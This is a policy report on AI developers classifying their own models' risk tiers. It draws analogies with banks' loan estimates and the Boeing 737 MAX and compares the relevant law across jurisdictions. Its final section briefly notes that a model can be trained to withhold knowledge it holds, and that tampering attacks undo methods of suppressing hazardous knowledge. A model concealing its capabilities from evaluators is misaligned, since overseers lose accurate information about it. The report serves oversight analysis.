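Commercial incentives probably push classifications down when the evidence leaves room for judgement, but there is too little evidence from AI to say by how much. The clearest measurements come from banks that rated their own loans, and an inquiry into the Boeing 737 MAX shows how the pressure can work inside a company. But AI developers have put some of their own models in higher tiers than they had to, which would be surprising if commercial incentives alone determined classifications.

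### Who pays for a mistake

A higher classification usually burdens the developer, which may have to build safeguards, delay a release, restrict who can use the model or, under OpenAI's rules for a Critical model, halt development. The developer bears most of the burden of classifying a model too high, but much of the harm from classifying it too low falls on other people.

An invented example shows how this could matter even to an honest company. Suppose the higher tier would cost a developer $20 million in delay and extra safeguards, and leaving a model in the lower tier when it belongs in the higher one would cause $1 billion of harm that the safeguards would have prevented. Counting all the harm, the higher tier is worth its cost whenever the chance that the model belongs there is above 2% ($20 million divided by $1 billion). But if the developer expects to pay for only a tenth of the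 harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, its own break-even point is 20%. Between 2% and 20%, the developer does better by choosing the lower tier, and it can truthfully defend that choice because the model probably does belong in the lower tier.

A classification that turns out too low is not, on its own, evidence that commercial incentives lowered it. The staff may have made an honest mistake. They may have believed what they wrote but judged unevenly, for instance by rechecking every alarming result and accepting the reassuring ones. Or someone may have knowingly reported the wrong classification.

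These explanations leave different evidence. Honest mistakes should be no more common where a company has more to gain, though they can still be biased in one direction. For example, weak elicitation lowers test scores even at a developer with no commercial motive. Motivated judgement should produce errors that grow with the money at stake, but this pattern is usually visible only across many decisions, because any single decision will have a respectable argument behind it. To establish deception, an investigator needs records of what people knew at the time, such as an internal figure that differs from the reported one.

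### Banks that rated their own loans

Banking offers a good test because there are many loans, and each either defaults or doesn't. A bank has to fund part of its lending with shareholders' money, called capital, to absorb losses. Under the older rules, the capital requirement for a company loan did not depend on the bank's own view of the borrower. Basel II, an international agreement that Germany introduced in 2007, let banks use their own models instead. The bank estimates the chance that a borrower will default within a year, and a lower estimate means it needs less capital.

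Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The limits of model-based regulation*, used German central bank records to track banks' estimates from 2008 to 2012. Of the 1,603 banks in their sample, 45 large ones adopted the new approach. Supervisors approved these banks' models one loan portfolio at a time, over several years. In the meantime, a bank's capital requirement depended on its estimates for some loans but not for others, and it reported estimates for both.

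Some firms had one loan of each kind, from two of these banks. Both banks estimated the chance that the firm would default, but only one could save capital by giving a lower estimate. For the same firm in the same year, estimates were 22% to 29% lower when they affected capital.

This comparison doesn't show which bank was wrong, so the researchers also looked at how many borrowers defaulted.

| | Estimate affects capital | Estimate does not affect capital |
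|---|---|---|
| Average predicted default rate | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, lowest and highest year | 2.1% to 3.0% | 1.9% to 2.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

For loans where the estimates affected capital, they were below the actual default rate in all five years. In a 2016 version of the paper, Behn and colleagues put the shortfall at 0.5 to 1 percentage points. For the other loans, the estimates were about right in 2008 and slightly too high afterwards. The recession can't easily explain the difference, because it affected both groups and the gap lasted through the recovery.

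The errors were also larger where banks had more to gain. The capital formula is steepest for safe borrowers, so a small reduction in a low estimate saves a lot of capital. In the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, the average estimate was 0.06% and the actual default rate was 0.53%. In the quarter with the highest estimates, the actual rate was only about 1.2 times the estimate. Banks with less capital to spare also gave lower estimates than better-capitalised banks for the same firm in the same year. By the researchers' rough calculation, using actual default rates would have raised the capital requirement on the unsecured part of these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

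It is harder to establish what the banks knew. They charged higher interest on the loans they reported as safer, even to the same firm in the same year, which suggests they knew about the risk. But the researchers had to infer interest rates from repayment patterns and company accounts, and could do so for only a small part of the sample. A bank can also charge more for reasons other than risk.

Loans made in the year after the reform had a shortfall about 0.8 percentage points larger in 2009, and about 1 point larger in 2010, than loans made in the year before. When an existing loan moved to the new rules, its estimate did not change significantly, so the banks do not seem to have simply marked down their old estimates. One possible reason for the larger shortfall among new loans is that loan officers left out unfavourable information that is hard to verify, such as doubts about a firm's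 management. This looks more like motivated judgement than fraud, and Behn and colleagues say their paper is not about outright fraud.

Competition could also produce underestimates without anyone deliberately lowering an estimate. If several banks compete for a borrower, the bank whose model is most optimistic may win the loan, so the loans a bank ends up with are disproportionately the ones its model gets wrong. The researchers can't rule this out, but it fits poorly with the higher interest rates, since an optimistic bank should be willing to lend at low rates. The mismatch between capital and losses was greater under the version of the rules that gave banks more discretion, which is evidence against another possible explanation, that supervisors had locked the banks into rigid models. The larger banks in the group underestimated default by less, which complicates the case that incentives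 were responsible.

Studies in other settings have confirmed the main finding. For example, Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) examined banks' trading instead of their lending and found that banks' losses exceeded their self-reported risk levels more often after their capital had fallen.

Supervisors had approved every model. But they examined hundreds of models one at a time, with few observations for each, and they did not see the interest rates. The researchers found the bias by pooling data from the banks and comparing the banks' estimates with what happened later. Someone who reviews a single classification, however carefully, may be unable to see such a pattern.

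### The Boeing 737 MAX

The loan records show only what banks reported. The Boeing case is more useful for seeing what staff said to each other, because Congress obtained the company's emails and meeting minutes. The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) after an 18-month inquiry in which they received about 600,000 pages of records.

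Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both, a system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor was giving it false readings. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, had delegated part of the certification work to "authorized representatives", Boeing employees who check designs on the agency's behalf.

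Boeing did not classify MCAS as safety-critical, a label that would have brought closer FAA scrutiny, and the FAA did not correct this. In June 2013, Boeing employees had agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. According to the minutes, they feared that if they emphasised it as a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". An authorized representative agreed with the plan.

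A 2011 contract with Southwest Airlines obliged Boeing to cut the price of each aircraft by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on another 191, so the requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

Boeing also had evidence that MCAS was dangerous. In a simulator test in 2012, one of its pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when the system activated unexpectedly, and described the result as "catastrophic". The FAA assumes in its guidance that a pilot will respond within four seconds. At least four authorized representatives knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. Boeing said it had not been required to share the documents recording the test.

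The minutes are unusually direct evidence of motive because they link the description of a system to the consequences of describing it differently. Other parts of the record look more like disorganisation. In 2016, Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the aircraft's tail at low speed and did not redo the failure analysis. The chief project engineer, who approved the change, told the committee he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor. Boeing's own survey that year suggests that ordinary pressure was widespread. Of the authorized representatives who responded, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

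The committee investigated because two aircraft had crashed, so its findings can't show how often delegated certification goes wrong. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the rules, and the committee accepted that representatives who stayed silent had not always broken them. It therefore blamed the regulatory system as well as the company. For AI, the more worrying point is that a manufacturer can keep a product in a lower risk category by choosing how to describe it, possibly without breaking any rule.

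### Where the parallels fail

In the quarter of German loans with the lowest estimated default risk, the banks' predictions implied about 36 defaults across about 59,500 yearly loan records. About 315 happened, a difference too large to be bad luck. AI developers' risk classifications can't be checked this way because AI has no equivalent of a default rate.

Suppose AI developers release 20 models and put the chance that each will cause a catastrophe at 0.06%, when it is really 0.53%. If the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no catastrophe is 89.9%, compared with 98.8% if the developers were right. A clean record is the most likely outcome either way, so it would be almost no evidence of whether the estimates were biased. Most developers don't publish such probabilities. They assign tiers, on scales that differ between companies, so outsiders can't use the German study's method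 of comparing separate estimates of the same quantity.

The comparison with Boeing is limited because Boeing's representatives were acting for an agency that could refuse to certify the aircraft, while OpenAI decided Astra's tier itself. Investigators could also trace both Boeing crashes to one system, whereas an attack planned with a model's help may leave no sign that the model was involved.

Another, perhaps more important, difference is that an AI developer usually writes the thresholds and decides what follows from crossing them. German banks could understate risk in their estimates, but regulators wrote the formula that turned an estimate into a capital requirement. If crossing a threshold becomes expensive, an AI developer can change the threshold and then classify its model accurately under the new one.

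### What AI developers have changed

Stelling and colleagues found that some developers, when revising their frameworks, made commitments weaker or less specific without a clear justification. They note that without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible adaptation from a retreat. OpenAI did give a reason for dropping persuasion from its framework in 2025, so outsiders can at least dispute it.

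xAI's case most resembles moving a threshold to fit a model. The company, which makes the Grok models, removed thresholds that had appeared in its draft framework and that Grok 4 exceeded. Commercial incentives could explain the removal, but so could a conclusion that the draft thresholds measured danger poorly, as early thresholds often do. Internal records could help to distinguish these explanations by showing whether staff doubted the thresholds before they saw Grok 4's scores or only afterwards.

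Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework explicitly allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risk landscape had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions are meaningful, but they still allow OpenAI to lower its standards because a rival's are low. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors' models could also lower standards across the industry.

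The frameworks also leave developers a lot of discretion over the most expensive decisions. Most of the twelve developers used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that this may be pragmatic, since nobody knows exactly what future models will require. But the German study found the worst mismatch where banks had the most discretion, and few AI developers describe strong internal checks on how they use theirs. Seven of the twelve scored 10% or less for having anyone whose job is to challenge management's risk decisions, and seven scored 0% for internal audit.

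Developers do better in some areas. Nine of the twelve developers scored at least 50% for setting out how they decide whether to go ahead with a model. Anthropic lets staff report breaches of its policy anonymously and promises to protect them from retaliation. Similar measures might have helped at Boeing, where some representatives were afraid to report pressure.

### When developers classify upward

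Developers have repeatedly chosen the higher classification when they were unsure, which is the strongest evidence against a simple downward bias. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Two months later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm. In 2026, OpenAI put Astra in the top tier for hacking when it could have argued for a lower one, and Anthropic raised its overall rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

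These decisions put some burden on the companies, and a developer that always took the easier option would not have made them. But the burden was limited. OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after it first said that the model might be Critical, with extra safeguards instead of a long halt. A developer's decision to choose the higher tier when this meant cancelling a major product would be more informative.

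A high capability tier can also be good publicity. A company that says its model has reached the top tier for hacking also tells customers that the model is very capable. A bank gains no such prestige by reporting that its borrowers are likely to default. The incentive to choose a low classification may therefore be weaker for capability tiers than for judgements where a high-risk finding has no publicity value, such as whether the safeguards are good enough.

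Fines should push classifications up, but they are small. Under California's SB 53, a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, and according to Stelling and colleagues it is still unclear what counts as a violation. In the invented example above, one fine is a twentieth of the cost of the higher tier, so it would not change the decision even if the developer were certain to be caught. Fining developers for breaking their own frameworks also gives them a reason to write vaguer ones.

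Lawsuits and damage to a company's reputation could cost far more, which gives developers a good reason to avoid a visible disaster and probably explains some of their caution. But Boeing had as much to lose as almost any company, and it still downplayed MCAS. The prospect of a ruinous accident restrains people only if they think the accident might happen, and motivated judgement makes them less likely to think so.

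### What this implies for AI

AI developers work under several of the conditions that allowed the German banks to understate risk. They make the estimate themselves, a higher estimate costs them money, and outsiders have trouble checking it. These conditions probably affect borderline classifications. But the AI evidence above doesn't show how large the effect is, and the German figure of 22% to 29% can't be used to estimate it because it describes loans under one set of rules in one country.

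Most of the evidence available to outsiders is consistent with either honest disagreement or judgement biased by commercial interests, and deception is even harder to rule out. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", given the record of other industries. They propose four levels of assurance for audits. Only at the highest, which they don't think is feasible yet, could an auditor rule out significant deception by the company.

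Researchers could still look for motivated judgement without waiting for disasters. For example, they could ask two teams, only one of which works for the developer, to classify the same model from the same evidence. This would copy the most useful feature of the German study, in which two parties with different amounts to gain estimated the same thing.

Another approach is to look at scores very close to a cut-off. If developers fixed their cut-offs in advance and did not steer their tests, these scores should fall below the cut-off about as often as above it. Out of 30 independent close results, 20 or more would fall below by chance only about 5% of the time. Astra's score on the viral vector test, just short of the cut-off, is one such result, though a single near miss is not evidence of steering. A study of these results would also need dated records of when each developer set its cut-offs,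 because a company that chose them after seeing the scores could produce any pattern.

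## When does the law accept a developer's own classification?

In most cases the law accepts a developer's classification until an authority finds a reason to review it. The European Union lets a company decide that its product is not high-risk. California lets frontier developers write their own risk scale and place their models on it, and New York will do the same from January 2027. The main exceptions are in the EU and China. A company that wants to keep its model out of the EU's category for the largest general-purpose models must persuade the European Commission, and Chinese officials review many AI services before the public can use them.

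### How a company can leave the EU's high-risk list

Annex III of the EU AI Act lists uses that normally make a system high-risk, in eight areas that include biometrics, education, hiring and the courts. A provider can still conclude that its own system is not high-risk if the system poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Under *Article 6*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, the provider needs only one of four grounds. The system must be intended to do one of these things:

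- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a person has already finished
- detect patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- prepare for an assessment in one of the listed areas

A system that profiles people can never use the exemption. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate something about a person, such as how well they are likely to do a job.

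All four grounds depend on what the system is "intended" to do, and the provider states that intention in its manuals, contracts and advertising. Boeing kept MCAS out of a stricter category by describing it as an addition to an existing system, and a software company could try something similar. The Commission's draft guidelines on classification are meant to prevent this. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, they require a provider to describe the system's purpose consistently in all its materials, and it cannot simply rely on a disclaimer or a narrow description. The Act required the Commission to issue guidelines by 2 February 2026, but they were still in draft in late July, as another law firm, Paul Weiss, noted.

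A provider that claims the exemption must write down its assessment before it sells the system and show it to national authorities on request. It must also register the system in an EU database. In November 2025 the Commission proposed abolishing this registration, but the final law, the Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026), kept it and shortened the form. *Annex VIII*, in the European Commission's edition, now requires contact details, the system's name and purpose, the ground for the exemption and whether the system is still on sale. The older wording, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, also required a short summary of the provider's reasons and a list of the countries where it sold the system.

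The shorter form, which legislators described as more proportionate, saves the provider very little work, because the provider still has to write out its reasoning for its own files. Outsiders, meanwhile, lose a good deal of information. Researchers could detect the bias in German banks' loan estimates because they could pool thousands of them. Someone who pools the entries in the EU database will learn which ground each provider chose, but not its reasoning.

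These classification rules do not apply yet. The Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The main reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. But providers and users of high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

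Once the rules apply, the check on a provider's classification comes after the system goes on sale. If a national market surveillance authority, which polices products on sale, has "sufficient reason" to think that an exempt system is high-risk, it must evaluate the system. If the system proves to be high-risk, the authority orders the provider to comply by a deadline. *Article 80*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, provides for fines if the provider misses the deadline or misclassified the system to avoid the requirements. The maximum fine, given in *Article 99* on the same site, is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies.

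The authorities may not have the staff to look for mistakes. Member states had until August 2025 to name a single point of contact for this work. By March 2026 only eight of the 27 had done so, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

### When an outside body must assess a system

A company that accepts the high-risk label must show that its system meets the Act's requirements, a step called conformity assessment. This usually involves no outsider either. Under *Article 43* (European Commission edition), companies assess their own systems in seven of the eight listed areas, through a procedure called internal control.

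Biometrics is the exception, because a provider of a biometric system can choose internal control only if it has fully applied official technical standards or specifications. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. The notified body examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation under the procedure in the European Commission's *Annex VII*. Because the standards are late, a biometrics company that had to comply today would probably need a notified body. The Commission can extend the requirement to the other seven areas, but must first consider whether internal control works and whether there are enough notified bodies.

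AI that forms part of a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device, follows the assessment procedure for that product. It counts as high-risk if it is a safety component and the product itself requires outside assessment. The European Union's Omnibus changed these rules in several ways:

- Software that serves only convenience, efficiency or performance, with no bearing on safety, is not a safety component.
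- Software whose failure would endanger health or safety is a safety component, whatever the provider calls it.
- A manufacturer that may assess its own product under the product's own rules keeps that option when it adds high-risk AI, provided it also applies standards or specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for such systems.
- Machinery moves to a separate track, under which the Commission will write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028.

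The second change is a useful safeguard against relying on a developer's description of its own software, because it depends on what happens when the software fails. The Annex III exemption has no safeguard as simple to apply, apart from the bar on profiling.

Conformity assessment also does not check whether a company was right to claim the exemption. Notified bodies assess only the systems that providers submit, and a company that has decided its product is not high-risk has no reason to submit it. This means no outsider has to examine that decision before the product goes on sale.

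The Omnibus also gave the Commission's AI Office sole authority over AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group, with exceptions such as regulated products and critical infrastructure. The AI Office is also responsible for any outside conformity assessment of these systems. Notified bodies carry out the assessment on the Commission's behalf, and the provider pays for it.

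### A hiring tool that claims the exemption

Suppose a small company with an annual turnover of €20 million launches a recruitment tool in 2028. The tool copies each applicant's qualifications, past employers and dates from their CV into a table. Recruiters use the table to decide whom to interview.

Hiring is a listed use, so the tool is high-risk unless an exemption applies. The company claims that the tool performs a narrow procedural task. It has a good case, because the draft guidelines give turning unstructured data into structured data as an example, according to the law firm Freshfields. The tool also doesn't evaluate people, so it probably doesn't profile them. The company writes up its assessment, registers the tool and starts selling it, without needing anyone to approve the claim.

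A year later, the company adds a score from 0 to 100 for how well each applicant matches the job, and sorts the table by score. The manual says that the score is "for information only" and that recruiters make every decision. Despite this disclaimer, the exemption no longer applies, because scoring a person's suitability for a job is profiling. But the company's database entry will still describe a tool that organises documents unless the company updates it.

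A national authority might learn of a wrong classification from a rival developer, an employer or its own checks of the database. Rejected applicants are less likely to complain, because they may not know the tool was used. The Act requires employers to tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them, but an employer that relies on the wrong classification will believe the tool is exempt and will not send the notice.

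The maximum fine for this company is €600,000, which is 3% of its turnover. If meeting the high-risk requirements would cost €200,000, a company that is caught and fined the full amount pays €800,000, because it must then meet the requirements as well. Evasion is therefore cheaper on average if the chance of this is below 25%. This calculation leaves out lost customers and lawsuits, which could matter more than the fine, and assumes that the company acted deliberately. If it sincerely believed its claim and corrected the mistake on time, Article 80 provides for no fine, though an authority might still try to penalise it for failing in a provider's ordinary duties.

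Small changes to the facts would change who is responsible. If an employer had added the score, the employer would have become the legal provider. The original company would have had to supply documentation and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that its tool must not be changed into a high-risk system. If the developer of a general-purpose model had built the tool on its own model, the AI Office, rather than a national authority, would supervise it. If the company had launched the simple version before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules would have covered it only after a significant change, and adding the score would probably count as one.

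Even if the company had accepted the high-risk label from the start, it would have assessed its own compliance. It would have had to manage risks, keep records and provide for human oversight, but no notified body would have examined the tool.

### General-purpose models with systemic risk

The EU has a separate category for general-purpose models "with systemic risk", and companies have much less control over this classification. A model belongs in the category if it has "high impact capabilities". Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's edition, the law presumes that a model has these if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

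A common rule of thumb gives the amount of computation as

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would need about 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. With 17 trillion tokens it would need about 1.02 × 10^25, just over. A developer chooses both numbers before it starts a training run, so it can usually tell in advance which side of the line the model will fall on.

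Under *Article 52*, in the European Commission's edition, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the condition or after it becomes known that it will. In its notification, the provider can argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the argument insufficient, the model stays in the systemic-risk category.

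The Commission can also designate a model that no one has notified, or one below the threshold whose capabilities or impact are equivalent. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Its criteria include the number of users and the model's benchmark results. A provider with new reasons can ask for a reassessment, but only once six months have passed since designation. The Commission must publish a list of the models in the category.

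The maker of a very large model must therefore convince the Commission before its model is excluded from the category, whereas the maker of a hiring tool can act on its own classification until an authority has reason to doubt it.

Computing power is an imperfect measure of danger, and the EU's threshold is becoming outdated. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were expected to exceed it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update despite calls from experts and governments. A threshold that is too low adds work for regulators and for companies with modest models. Without an update, the threshold may also miss dangerous models, since better training methods may let developers build them with less computation. The Commission can designate models below the threshold, but only if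 it learns about them.

A more serious limitation is that the category has only one level. It includes both GPT-6 Astra and much weaker models that barely passed 10^25 operations. The Commission settles whether a model is big enough to need an assessment. The provider must then test the model, assess its systemic risks and reduce them. The provider also makes the first judgement of how large those risks are, including whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon.

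### When the EU's code calls for outside evaluators

Most of the relevant companies have signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The code's safety and security chapter requires them to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate models with systemic risk, in addition to their own tests, but allows two exceptions.

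A company can skip outside evaluation of a given risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the full process. The company must know the earlier model well and have no sign that differences between the two would increase the risk. The exemption makes sense for a minor update, but the company makes the comparison itself, and its tests may miss a new ability that an outside evaluator would have looked for.

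The other exception applies when a company searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, but failed to appoint one. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Few organisations can test frontier models for the most dangerous abilities, so this could happen fairly often, at least in specialised fields. In both cases the company must justify itself in a report to the AI Office, so there is at least a record to check.

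Even when outsiders evaluate the model under the code, the company decides the classification. The code also requires companies to assign four internal responsibilities, which the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists as oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. A good internal assurance team could catch errors, but it would not make the classification independent.

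Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information and access to models, and to impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission says it will normally start with informal "technical compliance dialogues", though the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A 3% fine could be very large for a frontier developer. To impose one for a bad classification, however, the Commission would have to show that the developer broke a rule, and a debatable judgement may not break any.

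### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, regulates developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. In the framework, they must explain how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk and decide whether a model has reached them. The law defines catastrophic risk as a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

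When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. It also sends California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of risks from internal use of its models, normally every three months. It must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

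SB 53 does not require an audit. A developer must say how it uses outside assessors, but it could apparently comply by saying that it used none. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required annual third-party audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. This exception is sensible for honest mistakes, since no one could publish a risk assessment if every error were illegal. It is less suited to motivated judgement, because the attorney general would have to show that a sincere statement was unreasonable, which is hard when the test results are close to a threshold the developer set.

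Another difficulty is that a classification may not settle which safeguards a developer must apply. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, then accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing the model without the safeguards against misalignment that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law. Both sides accepted the High classification, but they disagreed about whether the framework required those safeguards for every model rated High in cybersecurity, or only for one that could also work autonomously for long periods.

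Disputes like this are likely to recur because SB 53 binds a company to its own document, and the company knows best what it meant. Only the attorney general can enforce the law in court, so a watchdog's complaint does not oblige anyone to rule on what the document means.

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments in 2026, it closely follows SB 53. It covers developers of a similar size and requires them to publish a framework and to report safety incidents, though within 72 hours rather than SB 53's 15 days. Like SB 53, it does not require an audit. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

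### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, puts extra duties on "high-impact" AI in areas such as health care, energy, hiring and lending. A company must review for itself whether its product is high-impact, and it can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to confirm the result in advance. The ministry normally has 30 days to reply and can extend the period.

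The maker of the hiring tool above could have used such a procedure before it added the score. But the procedure is optional in South Korea, so the companies with the weakest cases have the least reason to use it. The fines are also small, at most 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised not to impose them for at least the first year. They apply to violations such as failing to tell users about AI or ignoring a correction order, so a wrong classification does not lead directly to a fine.

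China requires official review for a different set of services. A company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, officials examine the filing and can test the model before the service launches. A national standard sets out how to do the assessment. For example, it calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable.

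A Chinese company therefore can't set its own pass mark, as OpenAI did for Astra's biology tests. But most of these tests concern what a model says, including whether it produces politically forbidden content, discriminates or infringes people's rights. A model could pass them and still be very good at hacking. Of the regulatory systems described here, China's has the strongest official check before release, but because that check mostly covers content, it would not show whether a model belongs in OpenAI's Critical tier.

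### The White House accord and Congress

No US federal law requires an outside check on a frontier developer's classifications. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). At the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

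The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, reports that each company must set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, but faces no penalty for missing the date. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies have also set a January date for board reviews.

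Under the accord, companies are to hire outside auditors, which neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires. How much this adds will depend on what the auditors examine and whether they can publish their disagreements with a company. The deadlines are also in an odd order, because companies are due to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are ready. An auditor could start by examining how a company classifies its models under its own framework, but would then be checking the company against its own rules.

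Some members of Congress want a compulsory check. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy and forbid developers to release the most advanced systems unless they took part. Violations would carry a penalty of at least $1 million a day. Other bills would override state laws such as SB 53. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

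### The rules compared

| Regime | Who classifies | Who checks | When | Penalty for error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, exemption for listed uses such as hiring | Provider | National authority, or the AI Office for a model developer's own systems | After sale, if there is reason for doubt; rules apply from 2 December 2027 | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, if deliberate or not corrected in time |
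| EU, biometrics and regulated products | Provider | Notified body in some cases, for conformity only | Before sale | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for breaching a provider's duties |
| EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Computing threshold or Commission decision | Commission | Provider notifies within two weeks | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| California, SB 53 | Developer | No routine check; the attorney general can sue | After publication | Up to $1 million per violation; none for reasonable statements made in good faith |
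| New York, RAISE Act | Developer | New state office; the attorney general can sue | From 1 January 2027 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million, for violations of the act |
| South Korea, high-impact AI | Company | Ministry, if the company asks | Before release, normally within 30 days | None directly; up to 30 million won for ignoring a corrective order |
| China, public generative AI services | Company assesses, officials decide on the filing | Cyberspace Administration | Before public launch | Orders to correct or suspend the service |
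| White House accord | Company | Auditor that the company hires | Auditor due by 31 December 2026 | None |

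## How much access does it take to check a classification?

The access an outsider needs depends on the claim being checked and on whether the outsider is looking for mistakes or deception. Showing that a classification is too low usually takes less access than confirming that it is right. Someone with an ordinary account can prove a developer wrong by getting a model to do what the developer said it couldn't. But a failed attempt doesn't show that the model lacks the capability, because the prompt may have been weak or a filter may have blocked the response.

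### Five claims and the evidence for them

A developer that puts a model in a low tier relies on several claims, often without stating them all.

| Claim | What the model's outputs can show | What else a checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| The model is below the threshold | One clear success can disprove it; failures support it only weakly | A version that rarely refuses, the developer's full results, and dated records of its cut-offs |
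| Testing brought out its full ability | Whether better prompts or tools raise the score | Transcripts of the developer's tests, and permission to train the model further |
| The developer removed hazardous data | Whether the model answers questions on the subject | Filtering records, searches of the training data, and permission to train the model further |
| The tested model is the deployed one | Whether both respond alike to the same prompts | Deployment settings and logs of changes |
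| The developer uses no riskier model internally | Nothing | A list of internal models, records of computing use, and interviews with staff |

Nobody can fully verify that testing brought out everything a model can do. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, points out that there is always some way to improve a model's performance on a task, so testers have no clear stopping point. A checker can verify a narrower claim, such as that the developer tried as hard as a well-funded attacker would, but only by finding out what the developer tried. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), a claim about a model's ability that leaves out how testers elicited it describes only one test set-up.

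Filtering records can show that a developer removed documents about dangerous pathogens, but the model may still have learned the same facts from other sources. Its outputs can't rule this out, because the developer may have trained it to withhold what it knows. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) found that attackers could undo every method it tested for suppressing hazardous knowledge.

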